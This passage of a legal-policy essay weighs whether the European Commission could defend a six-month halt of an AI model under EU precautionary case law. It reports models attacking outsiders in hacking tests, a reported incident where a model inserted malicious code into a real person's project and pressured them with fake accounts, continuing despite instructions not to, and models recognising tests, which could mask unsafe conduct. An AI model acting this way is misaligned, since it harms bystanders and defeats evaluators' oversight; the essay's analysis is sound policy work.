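Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both in the models' written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 per cent may not carry over to real networks. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attacked, but they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that the exercise was a test of their conduct. The researchers could not tell whether these models had become safer or only better at recognising the test.

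The Commission could lose the case by ignoring test awareness. It lost the titanium dioxide case because its experts had not properly allowed for the way the particles clumped together. A judge could likewise see that test awareness was relevant and that the Commission had left it out, without deciding how much it mattered.

The European Commission's implementing regulation lets it require access to inspect and modify a model's internal state while the model is running, a power few outside testers have. Researchers could use that access to look for signs that the model has recognised a test, or to see whether it acts differently when they suppress those signs. These methods are still imperfect, but a serious attempt to use them would count as part of a thorough assessment.

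A halt would be harder to justify if the model behaved well in every test. The Commission might argue, correctly, that good behaviour proves nothing if the model detected that it was being tested, but that is not evidence of danger either. If the mere possibility that a model behaves differently when tested could justify a halt, no test result could ever clear a model, and the rule against purely hypothetical risks would have no effect. The Commission's best answer would again come from *Gowan*, where unfinished test guidelines counted in its favour. AI testing is also unfinished. AISI records that an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice, and that questions about measurement remain open. Even so, judges are unlikely to accept a halt on that basis when the maker does not have to prove that its product is safe.

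### A real incident

In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model tried to insert malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected with the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. It went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

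Suppose the new model had done the same. In the BSE cases, the Court of Justice said that SEAC's announcement had turned a theoretical hypothesis into a possibility. An attack on a real person would have a similar effect, because the company could no longer say that the model misbehaved only in simulations. The Commission would almost certainly have enough evidence to act.

The company would probably argue that the model thought its target was part of the exercise. In August, AISI could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real. The October investigation made this defence much weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident without an internet connection, using a summary of the model's earlier work. They removed misleading words that had made real people sound simulated, then added up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the target was a real outsider.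 With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, which they say led Mythos 5 to favour whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was a simulated character, although many human programmers keep such files. If they are right, the defence weakens the company's case, because a model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated could also do so outside a test. OpenAI has found models expressing the belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic.

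The company could also blame the testers, who had connected the model to the internet and switched off its safeguards. Such attacks may well be rarer in ordinary use, but there is still evidence that they can happen, and some customers also give models internet access.

Its best reply is that nobody lost control. The model broke its limits, but there is no indication that AISI was unable to end the exercise. An unauthorised attack is serious without being a step towards a machine that people can't switch off. The incident is direct evidence of the risk that a model attacks outsiders and its operators fail to notice in time, but only weak evidence of the risk that people permanently lose control. The Commission would therefore be wise not to base its decision on takeover alone. It could define the risk as such attacks and mention permanent loss of control as the worst possible outcome.

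The researchers admit that their findings come only from hacking exercises and may not apply to other kinds of work, and that they rely heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. The company would quote these reservations. But *Pfizer* does not require conclusive evidence, and the judges in that case wanted expert advice to the Commission to state its limits, as the researchers do here.

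### Safeguards and restricted access

If the Commission had good test results or a real incident as evidence, its decision would be most vulnerable on proportionality. The company would argue that it could reduce the danger without leaving the market, and would propose several ways to do so.

The obvious alternative to a halt is to keep the safeguards switched on. According to AISI's abstract for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in public use. If the Commission relied on such results without testing the public version, it would be assessing a product that ordinary customers cannot buy. It should test both versions. If the public version also attacked outsiders, this objection would no longer apply. If it did not, a full halt would be hard to defend without evidence that users could get round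 the safeguards.

The company could also offer to give the model clearer instructions. The replayed incident suggests that this would help but not be enough, since Mythos 5 usually but not always followed the instruction not to attack. Closer monitoring has a similar weakness if the monitor accepts the model's explanations.

Restricting what the model can do is more promising. The feared harm depends on the model working alone for long periods with access to other people's systems. The company could turn off those functions in the EU and keep selling a chatbot that answers questions. It could also limit the autonomous version to customers who run it in a closed environment, which is how AISI responded to the incident. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A hospital or a bank might meet that standard, but many smaller customers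 could not.

If the only evidence were test results, this kind of restriction would probably deal with most of the danger, and the judges might well find that the Commission had no good reason for a full halt. After a real incident, the Commission could argue that nobody yet knew which functions were safe and that it needed time to find out. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in the BSE cases. The argument would be convincing for some weeks, but less so in the fifth month if the Commission had still not tested the company's proposals.

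The Commission would also need to weigh the drawbacks of a halt against its benefits, as its guidelines of 2000 call for. The court explained in *Alpharma* that judges will hold an institution to its published guidelines under the principle of equal treatment (paragraph 140). A short comparison would probably be enough. It should include people who depend on the model for important work, such as researchers testing treatments or security teams looking for flaws in their own networks, because a halt can leave them less safe. The Commission would give up little by exempting these users, and the exemption would make the halt much easier to defend.

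### Rivals with similar models

Almost all the European cases of BSE were in the United Kingdom, so the Court of Justice could treat British beef differently from French or German beef. An AI company would have a stronger claim that it had been treated unequally. Järviniemi and colleagues list incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. If the Commission halted one of these models and left the others on sale, the company could fairly ask why. France's ban on CBD from hemp looked doubtful partly because France apparently allowed synthetic CBD.

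The Commission could answer with the test results if it had run the same tests on the rival models. A large difference in attack rates is an objective reason to treat two models differently. If the rates were similar, the Commission would have to restrict both models or explain another relevant difference, such as weaker monitoring or a much larger number of customers. It could start with the most dangerous model, but if it left the others unrestricted indefinitely, its claim that the risk was serious would lose credibility.

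Rivals also make it less certain that a halt would achieve anything. Customers might move to a similar model within days. Even if no other leading company offered one, a model with similar abilities might become available for anyone to download during a six-month halt. AISI found that recent models with published weights performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, and it points out that users could remove such a model's safeguards.

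The halt could still have some benefit, though the company would conclude that it was pointless. A customer who switched might end up with a safer model, because models with similar abilities do not necessarily have a similar tendency to attack outsiders. AISI also treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a halt could add to that time if the Commission let security teams keep using the model.

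A bigger weakness is that the company could keep running the model outside the EU, so a halt would reduce the danger without removing it. EU judges have accepted partial measures before. In *Alpharma*, they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though experts broadly agreed that human medicine was the main cause of antibiotic resistance in people. The Commission would only have to claim that the halt reduced the risk, and show roughly how.

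### Six months with a changing product

The end date would help the Commission defend the halt in court. The export ban on British beef had none, and the Court of Justice was satisfied with a promise to review it. But a deadline is of little use unless the model is tested before then. The Commission should say at the start which tests are needed, who will run them and what result would end the halt early.

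An AI company can retrain its model in a few weeks and submit a version that no longer attacks anyone, whereas beef and bacitracin zinc stayed the same while scientists studied them. Because the Commission must adapt a measure to new knowledge, it would have to examine the new version promptly rather than wait for the six months to end. The Commission's evaluators would face the problem that AISI had with Anthropic's newer models, whose good results might reflect either safer behaviour or better recognition of tests. Because the original model had given grounds for concern, the Commission could probably ask for more evidence before lifting the halt, but not for proof that the new version was harmless.

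If the evidence were still unclear after six months, the Commission could extend the halt, but it would need fresh reasons each time. The 2025 pesticide judgments concerned extensions that favoured producers, but the court's objection to automatic extensions should apply equally to a restriction.

The General Court would probably rule long after the halt had ended. The company could normally still get a judgment if it wanted damages or feared another halt, but by then its customers might have moved to rivals. It could ask for an expedited procedure or for a suspension of the halt, but a judge would be reluctant to grant a suspension if the Commission had evidence of serious danger to the public. The company would have a better chance of a suspension if the Commission's case were purely theoretical.
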